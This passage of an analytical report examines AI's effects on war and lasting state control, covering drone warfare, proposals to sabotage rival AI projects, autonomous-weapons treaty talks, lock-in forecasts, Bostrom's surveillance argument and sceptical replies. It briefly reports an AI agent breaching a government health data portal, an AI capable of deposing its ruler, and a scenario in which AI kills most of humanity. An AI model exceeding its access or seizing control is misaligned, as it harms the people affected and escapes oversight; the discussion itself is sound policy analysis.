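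Drones may therefore increase the number of small attacks while making each one less likely to escalate. It is unclear whether this leads to more war, and the American record is a limited guide because most of those strikes hit armed groups with no serious air defences. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), argued for this reason that the drones of the time would do little to change relations between well-armed states. In Ukraine both armies have enormous numbers of drones and use them to kill each other's troops, so soldiers still die in large numbers. Automation reduces a side's casualties mainly when its enemy lacks it. An overconfident leader could still start a war in the mistaken belief that few of their own soldiers would die.

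### Attacking a rival before it pulls ahead

The third mechanism is the commitment problem on the scale of great powers. A state that foresees a large, rapid shift in power may prefer to fight before it happens. Governments have attacked technology programmes for this reason. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas an attack by the United States or China on the other's data centres would risk war between two nuclear powers.

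Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the fear of attacks on AI projects could deter states from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A government that saw a rival close to building it would fear that the rival would either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. The government would therefore want to stop the project, and its options would range from spying and covert cyberattacks on the training process to missile strikes on data centres. Rivals know this, so none can expect to complete a bid for dominance without interference. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers.

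They also propose ways to make this arrangement safer. Governments could state which projects they would attack, build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection of one another's work. The bargaining model offers some support for the arrangement, because it links preventive war to large, fast shifts in power. A state that can slow its rival by sabotage has less to fear from waiting, and so less reason to start a wider war.

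Critics doubt that the threat would work or stay limited. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford questions whether governments could tell how close a rival was, or could count on an attack to set it back for long. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation also doubt that the proposal would bring stability. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that nobody could overlook, whereas this proposal requires a government to act on an intelligence estimate of what a rival might soon build. If the estimate is too high, the government could start a war over a threat that didn't exist.

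A defender can fairly reply that, while data centres remain exposed, deterrence does not need certainty, since even a one-in-three chance of losing a project that cost hundreds of billions of dollars might make its owner more cautious. But a government that expects sabotage will try to protect its data centres by moving them underground or spreading the work over many sites, and its rival will see its chance to interfere disappearing. This is another foreseeable shift in power, and it gives the rival the same motive to strike early. The proposal seems most plausible if governments agree to keep their projects vulnerable, but that agreement would require much of the trust that the proposal is meant to do without.

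The current gap between the leading powers gives little reason for a preventive attack. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes China as slightly behind the United States at the cutting edge. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A state with that belief would normally prefer to keep racing rather than attack. The motive to attack would become much stronger if one country's AI began to speed up its own development and the other country saw no way to keep up.

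### What armies use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Not every military drone is an autonomous weapon. The pilot of a remotely operated drone may make every choice, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Armies often do not disclose how much people were involved in a particular strike.

The best-documented AI systems used in Gaza and Iran, Israel's Lavender and the US military's Maven, proposed targets. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The United States has not said whether it used AI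 in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, so that strike is not evidence about such systems.

People formally decide on each attack, so neither Lavender nor Maven is an autonomous weapon. Both could still make a war more destructive by supplying targets faster than staff officers could find them by hand.

In Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals, so a pilot may lose control of a drone just before it reaches its target. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), which draws on the Guardian, describes "last-mile" drones, in which AI takes over for the final approach. If the pilot has already chosen the target, the software only guides the weapon to it, but the military gain can still be large. Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put the share of drones that hit their target at 10 to 20 per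 cent under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation.

There are also reports of weapons that choose their own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which it said could attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, cites activists as saying that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but not widely. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees the laws of war, calls autonomous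 weapons "already a reality" and warns of their widespread development and use. The two accounts may differ partly because the ICRC's definition does not require AI, so it can include older and simpler weapons.

### "Slaughterbots" nine years later

"Slaughterbots", a short film about autonomous weapons, is useful as a forecast because it is specific. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released it in November 2017. In the film, a company presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the victim's head. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and, later, thousands of students who had shared a political video.

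| In the film | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Small, cheap drones hunt individual people | True in Ukraine, mostly with human pilots |
| Drones choose victims by face and online activity | No publicly confirmed attack |
| Thousands of drones attack together without pilots | Only much smaller groups in known combat use |
| Nobody can tell who sent them | Sometimes true of single attacks, but not of a mass killing |
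| Victims have almost no defence | False for soldiers, who use jammers, nets and guns; partly true for civilians |

In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had used drones to pursue and kill civilians in Kherson province, and classed the killings as crimes against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on video. Small drones did let attackers hunt people one by one, as the film predicted, but these attackers did not need AI to choose their victims.

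Scharre replied to the film in December 2017 with *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He thought it depended on several doubtful assumptions, including that governments would mass-produce such drones for mass killing, that nobody would find a defence and that terrorists would obtain large numbers of them. His doubts have held up so far. The war in Ukraine has been an unusually hard test of his doubt about defences, since each side has a strong reason to defeat the other's drones. But the film's supporters meant it as a warning about what would follow without a treaty, and it gave no date. The technical gap has also narrowed, because face recognition and autonomous flight both exist. The main remaining steps are to produce large numbers of drones that combine the two and to decide to use them against a crowd.

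### Is a human decision a brake?

Campaigners want attacks to require human approval partly because they expect a person to stop some of the mistakes a machine would make. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had minutes to judge the warning, and he told his superiors that it was false. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered it.

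Petrov said in later interviews that he doubted the warning because he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. A program built to pass on any high-confidence satellite warning would have passed this one on. Having a person there helped because Petrov could compare the warning with knowledge that was not in the satellite data.

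The Petrov case is less reassuring about human judgement in general. Petrov could not launch anything himself, so if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and they might also have doubted the report. He said afterwards that he had never been sure, and that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey orders, might have acted differently. It is also only one case, and people remember it because it ended well. A fair estimate of how often human judgement prevents disaster would have to include the occasions when it caused one.

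One such occasion was 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members under stress told the captain that it was descending. In Petrov's case, by contrast, the data were false and he rejected them. In the 2003 case mentioned earlier, operators of a US missile defence system trusted a wrong classification and did not intervene.

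Human approval is therefore a safeguard only when the people giving it have time to think, some information that does not come from the system they are checking, and the freedom to say no without ruining their careers. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name has almost no time to think and may have little independent information. Human approval also does nothing to prevent a war that a leader wants. It is most valuable against accidents, including the flash war, but in those same situations the pressure for speed gives armies a reason to remove it.

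### What governments have agreed

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has worked on autonomous weapons under the convention for years. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In a resolution at its eightieth session, the UN General Assembly urged the convention's members to complete this work "with a view to future negotiations".

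The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks, and rules on accountability. The governments remained far apart, according to the automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

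The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's president, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had produced no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

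Most governments wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons. The campaign's own count, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, had 98 in favour halfway through the conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, where no single state has a veto, though it would bind only the countries that joined. Such a treaty might still make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not directly reduce the risk of a flash war between powers that had stayed out.

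China and the United States have meanwhile discussed narrower measures. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to talk about AI risk (White House, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson*, 2024), and that November the two presidents affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed on a government dialogue about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents but kept its chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). After the presidents' summit later that month, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to establish a channel and would hold their next exchange by November (ChinaTechNews, *US,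 China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as planned (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

Such a channel would be too slow to interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds, but it could help a government decide afterwards whether an intrusion was an attack or an accident. This question became practical in 2026, when Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as VOA reports. A similar breach of a Chinese military network during a crisis might easily look deliberate. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia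 de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report such incidents to the government, and that in China several agencies share the oversight.

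## The forecast of total and lasting control

Totalitarian regimes demand complete obedience from the whole population, and most have so far lasted no more than a few decades. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Communist Party ruled Russia for 74. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in a post on Econlib (2005) that the best thing one can say about such regimes is that the main ones did not last very long. People who forecast lasting control think AI could remove the causes that made these regimes short-lived.

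### How totalitarian rule has ended

Stephen Clare describes those causes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers addressing global problems. He names foreign competition, resistance at home, and the death or departure of a leader. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. In Romania, an uprising overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, after the army changed sides. Change through succession is usually slower. Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he had, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives. Caplan considers succession the key to how long such regimes last.

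These causes often work together. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power through an ordinary succession and loosened the party's control, which gave independence movements in the Soviet republics room to grow. The Soviet Union's nuclear weapons deterred invasion but could not prevent this. A ruler who wants lasting control therefore has to prevent all three causes.

The most common threat to dictators comes from insiders in their own regimes. Insiders removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed 32, according to Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). A coup can replace the ruler and leave the regime in place, so these figures are better evidence of how long leaders last than of how long regimes do.

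### Four tools for a ruler

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the best-known recent version of the forecast in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines AI capable enough to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and describes four ways a government could use it to take or keep power.

The forecast describes four ways AI could help a ruler gain and keep total control. Millions or billions of armed drones, each with its own AI and all directed by a more powerful one, might defeat any army and also follow every citizen around. AI surveillance could break into computer systems, make sense of all the world's electronic communications, and then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. AI propaganda would work through personal assistants that got to know their users over years and gradually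 shaped their opinions. AI could also give the ruler strategic advice, including how best to use the weapons, surveillance and propaganda.

All of this assumes AI much more capable than today's, and the evidence differs from tool to tool. Drones and automated surveillance already exist in weaker forms. For propaganda, Amodei points to the strong psychological hold that chatbots have on some users. But those users chose to keep talking to them, so their cases are weak evidence that a government could win over most of a hostile population.

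Even imperfect surveillance could prevent a revolt, because large groups have many chances to be detected. If, for example, organising a protest takes 100 private conversations and the police have a 1 per cent chance of detecting each one, the organisers have a 37 per cent chance of escaping notice (0.99 to the power of 100). If AI raises the detection rate to 5 per cent, their chance falls to 0.6 per cent.

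A plot among a few insiders that takes only ten conversations would still have a 60 per cent chance of staying secret at the higher rate. Better surveillance might therefore protect a ruler much better against crowds than against colleagues, who are the more common danger. A ruler would presumably respond by watching colleagues most closely, but would still depend on the people who run the surveillance.

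### Whether other countries could stop it

Amodei also worries that a country with a large lead in AI could conquer the others. He expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. The threat of nuclear retaliation might deter an attack, but Amodei argues that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He also thinks a country might fall gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

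He admits that none of this may be feasible. An attacker would need to disable nearly every weapon, because a single surviving missile submarine could still destroy dozens of cities, and the attacker could not test the plan beforehand. Nuclear weapons are therefore a strong objection to the forecast of world conquest, but not to the forecast of lasting control within a nuclear-armed state. Such a state is already well protected against foreign defeat, so AI would only have to deal with resistance and succession.

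Another objection is that defences will improve too. Other countries can build their own drones, and better software can block cyberattacks. Amodei accepts this only where the defenders have comparably powerful AI, which is why he wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. (That policy would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition.) Even a balance between countries would not protect people from their own government, since citizens would have no powerful AI of their own. The world could then settle into several blocs, each controlling its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

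Rulers would still be less secure in a world of several blocs than in a single world state. Each bloc would have to keep up with the others, and people in the harshest bloc might learn that life was better elsewhere. 80,000 Hours adds that new technology could help resistance movements too, for example by making information easier to share.

### Soldiers and officials who could refuse

Every past dictator has needed other people to carry out orders, and those people have sometimes refused. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Amodei argues that this need for human cooperation limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, and that AI would remove the limit.

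Refusal has always been an unreliable safeguard, however. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership removed him and found others who obeyed, and the army killed hundreds of people or more. Refusal tends to work when many people refuse at once, or when the leadership has no time to replace those who do.

Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. A ruler with a drone army would no longer need tens of thousands of soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, but would still need people to build, supply and repair the drones, and above all people who could change the drones' instructions. Amodei calls this the problem of too few "fingers on the button". Those few people would be easier to select, watch and reward than an army, but each would have much more power and might use the drones against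 the ruler. For the forecast to hold, the ruler must therefore either trust a small technical staff or have AI that can do their jobs too.

The AI would have to be obedient too. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders. A legal panel or judges might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to recognise legitimate oversight. He also wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by the police. If the training worked, machines could refuse unlawful orders more consistently than soldiers do. But a government that controlled the training could leave out the part about legitimate oversight, so the proposal helps mainly where courts and legislatures still have power over the government.

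### Ruling after death

Rulers have long tried to avoid the succession problem by prolonging their lives. Several Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained lead, and Kim Il-sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AI might make a longer life unnecessary, because a ruler could leave an AI system in charge with instructions to pursue the same aims indefinitely.

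*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether that could work. They argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost without error, and to build institutions that competently pursued those goals for millions of years or longer. If most of the world's military and economic powers supported such an institution, they see little that could remove it. The goals could be benign, so this kind of lock-in need not be totalitarian.

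Digital storage makes preservation fairly easy. Suppose each stored bit, a 0 or 1, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in a year, and the system keeps three copies and resets every bit to the majority value once a year. An error then survives only if at least two copies of the same bit flip in the same year, and the chance of that is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance is about one in 100 million. Human institutions have nothing similar, because each generation of officials has to learn the founder's aims again and may understand them differently or stop caring about them.

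Perfect copying preserves the words of an instruction, but someone still has to decide what "protect the party's leadership" means in unforeseen circumstances. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing the original AI and consulting it when a question arises. The system could restart from the same state each time, so its judgement would not change over the centuries. This only helps if the original AI's goals matched the ruler's. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee that, and nobody could run a trial lasting several centuries.

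The handover would also be dangerous for the ruler. An AI powerful enough to enforce a ruler's wishes after death would also be powerful enough to depose the ruler beforehand. A cautious ruler might delay the transfer until the end of life, but that would give generals and relatives an opportunity to prevent it, and they would have good reason to, since the plan would end their own chance to rule. Succession might therefore remain the weakest point even for a government with excellent surveillance and machines that follow orders.

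### What the probability estimates mean

80,000 Hours estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology will make entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group will then try it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. The product is about 0.3 per cent. Someone who used 50, 50 and 20 per cent instead would get 5 per cent, 16 times as high. Few people could show from evidence which set of inputs is right.

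In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan made his own estimate of how likely it was that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

| Estimate | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, over about a century | None | 0.3% |
| Same calculation with 50%, 50% and 20% | None | 5% |
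| Caplan, over a thousand years | None | 5% |
| Caplan, over a thousand years | The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Caplan, over a thousand years | The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

80,000 Hours' figure of 0.3 per cent and Caplan's of 5 per cent are closer than they look, because Caplan's covers ten centuries. If the risk were the same in every century, his figure would mean about 0.5 per cent per century. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Caplan wrote before modern AI and counted only a regime that covered the world, whereas 80,000 Hours' estimate depends mainly on AI arriving this century.

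Caplan's conditional figures are more informative than his total. He puts the chance at 25 per cent if there is only one country, which is 250 times the 0.1 per cent he gives if the number of countries does not fall. If he thought that any fall in the number would be at least as dangerous as no fall, his total of 5 per cent implies that he gave a single world state a probability of at most about 20 per cent. Someone who put that probability at 1 per cent, and used 0.1 per cent for all other cases, would get a total of only about 0.35 per cent. Most of Caplan's forecast therefore depends on whether countries unite, which is mainly a political question.

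Caplan's discussion of technology is also mostly about who controls it. He would lower his estimate to 3 per cent if cheap genetic screening for personality traits became available and parents were free to decide how to use it, and raise it to 10 per cent if governments extensively regulated the screening.

The 0.3 per cent figure may leave out an important route, because its last step requires a ruler to gain a decisive advantage over rivals. 80,000 Hours also describes a government that entrenches itself in one large country without such an advantage, and suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Its estimate is also low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the low figure does not justify resisting less. None of these figures comes from counting similar cases. They help show which assumptions matter most, but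 they are compatible with almost any level of concern from mild to serious.

### Surveillance to prevent a catastrophe

A government might also introduce total surveillance for a reason that most people accepted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or have mixed good with harm, but a "black ball" would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people today.

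Bostrom considers the usual remedies and finds none that works in general. Governments might fail to keep the method secret, could not withdraw materials that are already everywhere, and could not deter people who don't mind dying. That leaves what he calls preventive policing, in which the state watches everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it. A country that refused to do this would endanger all the others, so he concludes that some vulnerabilities would also require strong global governance.

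Bostrom describes an extreme version called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. When it detects something suspicious, a human officer looks at the video and can speak to the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's 8.2 billion people, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year.

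Bostrom's $140 assumes that prices may fall, and he does not claim that anyone could build the system for that amount now. Staffing would probably not make the system unaffordable. If officers spent five minutes a month on the average person, it would need about 4.5 million full-time officers, roughly one for every 1,800 people. That workload assumes the software sends them few false positives. This version of total surveillance would still rely on millions of people who could refuse to take part, unless AI replaced them as well.

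Bostrom sees two ways such a system might win political support. Societies might adopt it gradually because each step was convenient, or a disaster might frighten governments into building it quickly. He expects that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He adds that more control at home could make wars between states worse, since modern states used efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda to fight their bloodiest wars.

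In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no freer neighbours for its citizens to envy. If a person accepts Caplan's 25 per cent estimate and considers permanent tyranny as bad as a civilisation-ending catastrophe, a world government would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. Supporters of global governance could reply that countries can jointly enforce rules on a few dangerous technologies without merging into one state, and that this should carry much less risk.

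Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends the surveillance he describes. 80,000 Hours calls it a mistake to read him as an advocate, because his argument concerns what would be necessary if the hypothesis were true. Bostrom writes that he says almost nothing about the possible downsides, and that readers should not infer that the downsides are unimportant. He chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers how else the device could be used. But he also writes that the protection such a system offers is a "considerable reason in favor" of bringing about comprehensive surveillance and global governance, and that the reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is.

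A commenter quoted that passage in reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom. The essay's author accepted that some of its wording was sloppy, and said that Bostrom argues for surveillance "pro tanto", meaning that he offers a reason that other reasons may outweigh. This seems the fairest reading. Bostrom gives governments an argument for such a system, though he does not propose building it, and they could use the argument without his qualifications. The argument is weaker for present policy than for his imagined world, since it applies in full only if a black ball exists, surveillance can stop its use, and nothing less drastic can.

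### Domestic surveillance in democracies

Democracies have courts, elections and laws that restrict the use of the army at home. Amodei worries that AI could be used to get around these safeguards because so few people would need to cooperate. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely. He finds autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice harder cases, because democracies may need both for defence.

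The Fourth Amendment restricts surveillance in the US by prohibiting unreasonable searches, but Amodei thinks it would probably allow the government to record everything people say to each other in public. Until recently nobody could have sorted through that many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and infer the political loyalties of most citizens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also notes that government agencies can buy information that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wants Congress to prohibit this.

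Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense concerned the same gap in the law. In a public statement in February 2026, Amodei said that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He also argued that fully autonomous weapons lack the judgement of professional troops. Anthropic therefore wanted to keep its two exceptions in the contract, although it supported most other military uses of Claude.

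The department replied that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, and that it had no interest in such surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company setting limits on military operations, and wanted access to Anthropic's model for every lawful use. In court, the government also argued that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. Both sides had a reasonable point. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's managers. However, a promise to obey the law protects people only from what the law forbids, and the two sides disagreed about whether existing law covers what AI has made possible.

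The courts have not settled that disagreement, because the cases concern the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic won one of the two rulings so far and lost the other, and as of late November 2026 the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case Anthropic lost. Even a complete victory would protect only Anthropic's right to refuse such contracts. One company's refusal does little to stop the government if it can find another supplier, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within about a day of the talks breaking down. The dispute is evidence that a democratic government will push hard for unrestricted access to AI, but not that the government planned to watch everyone.

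In the July 2026 essay discussed earlier, Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argue that AI surveillance would hold back social progress because people who expect to be watched censor themselves. This could happen under an elected government. Schneier explained the reasoning in a 2018 essay, *Surveillance Kills Freedom By Killing Experimentation*. Before a majority accepts something like same-sex relationships or marijuana use, some people have to try it while it is still illegal or widely condemned. Others then find out that it does little harm, and eventually the law changes. If the police had caught every early offender, the majority might never have had a reason to change its mind.

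This argument needs fewer assumptions than the forecast of lasting control. It assumes only that surveillance is good enough to make people cautious and that the authorities enforce laws consistently, without a dictator, drone army or immortal AI. The predicted harm is also smaller, and easier to reverse because an elected legislature could still repeal the laws or ban the surveillance. But public demand for repeal might be weak if few people had seen anyone break them and come to no harm.

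## The view that both forecasts are overdrawn

Most sceptics of these forecasts accept that AI will become far more capable. They doubt that this leads as directly to war or lasting control as the forecasters suppose. Some think institutions change too slowly, and others expect rivals and citizens to get AI too. A further objection is that machines have no motives of their own, and another is that politics decides how people use a technology. (Sceptics also cite the false positives of surveillance and the poor record of past predictions.)

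### How fast institutions change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which allows for very large effects. They separate inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to adopt them and spreading them through society. A breakthrough in methods does not necessarily speed up the later steps. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

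They expect high-stakes uses to spread especially slowly, because mistakes can do serious harm and are hard to foresee. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and hospitals are among the most cautious. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone in 2030. In that scenario, the most important adopters are the AI companies, the government and the military.

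Each side can point to some evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) also cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth was still average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. AI Futures Project instead cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025.

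The two sides also count adoption differently. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from 2023. Many of the other doctors who used AI used it for routine jobs such as transcribing notes.

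How doctors and factory owners adopt technology is a poor basis for predictions about war and surveillance. The US military's use of Maven in Iran shows that an army can adopt AI even for decisions about whom to kill. Safety concerns slow adoption only where the adopter worries about mistakes, and a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people has less reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in their 2026 essay that an attacker can do harm without going through organisations' slow process of adopting technology. Their argument is therefore much stronger about jobs and economic growth than about war or surveillance.

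Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) write in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three of the scenario's authors, that the normal-technology view will have failed if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within the next decade. They define this as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor add in their newsletter that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which they do not think is close. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes one from August 2026 titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". A more direct test of the forecasts of war and control is how long armies and police forces take to put a new AI capability into routine use.

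### Whether defenders can keep up

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's stay roughly the same. He concentrates on the ending in which an AI called Consensus-1 silently infects most of humanity with engineered germs and then triggers them with a chemical spray. In the same scenario, cancer is cured by 2029. Buterin argues that a world with that technology could also fit its buildings with air filters, ultraviolet lamps and sensors that detect unknown viruses.

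He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold. A person with measles, who typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, would then infect no more than about one, and the outbreak would stop growing. But the measures have to work nearly everywhere. If they did nothing in the places where half of all infections happen, the total cut would be less than twofold.

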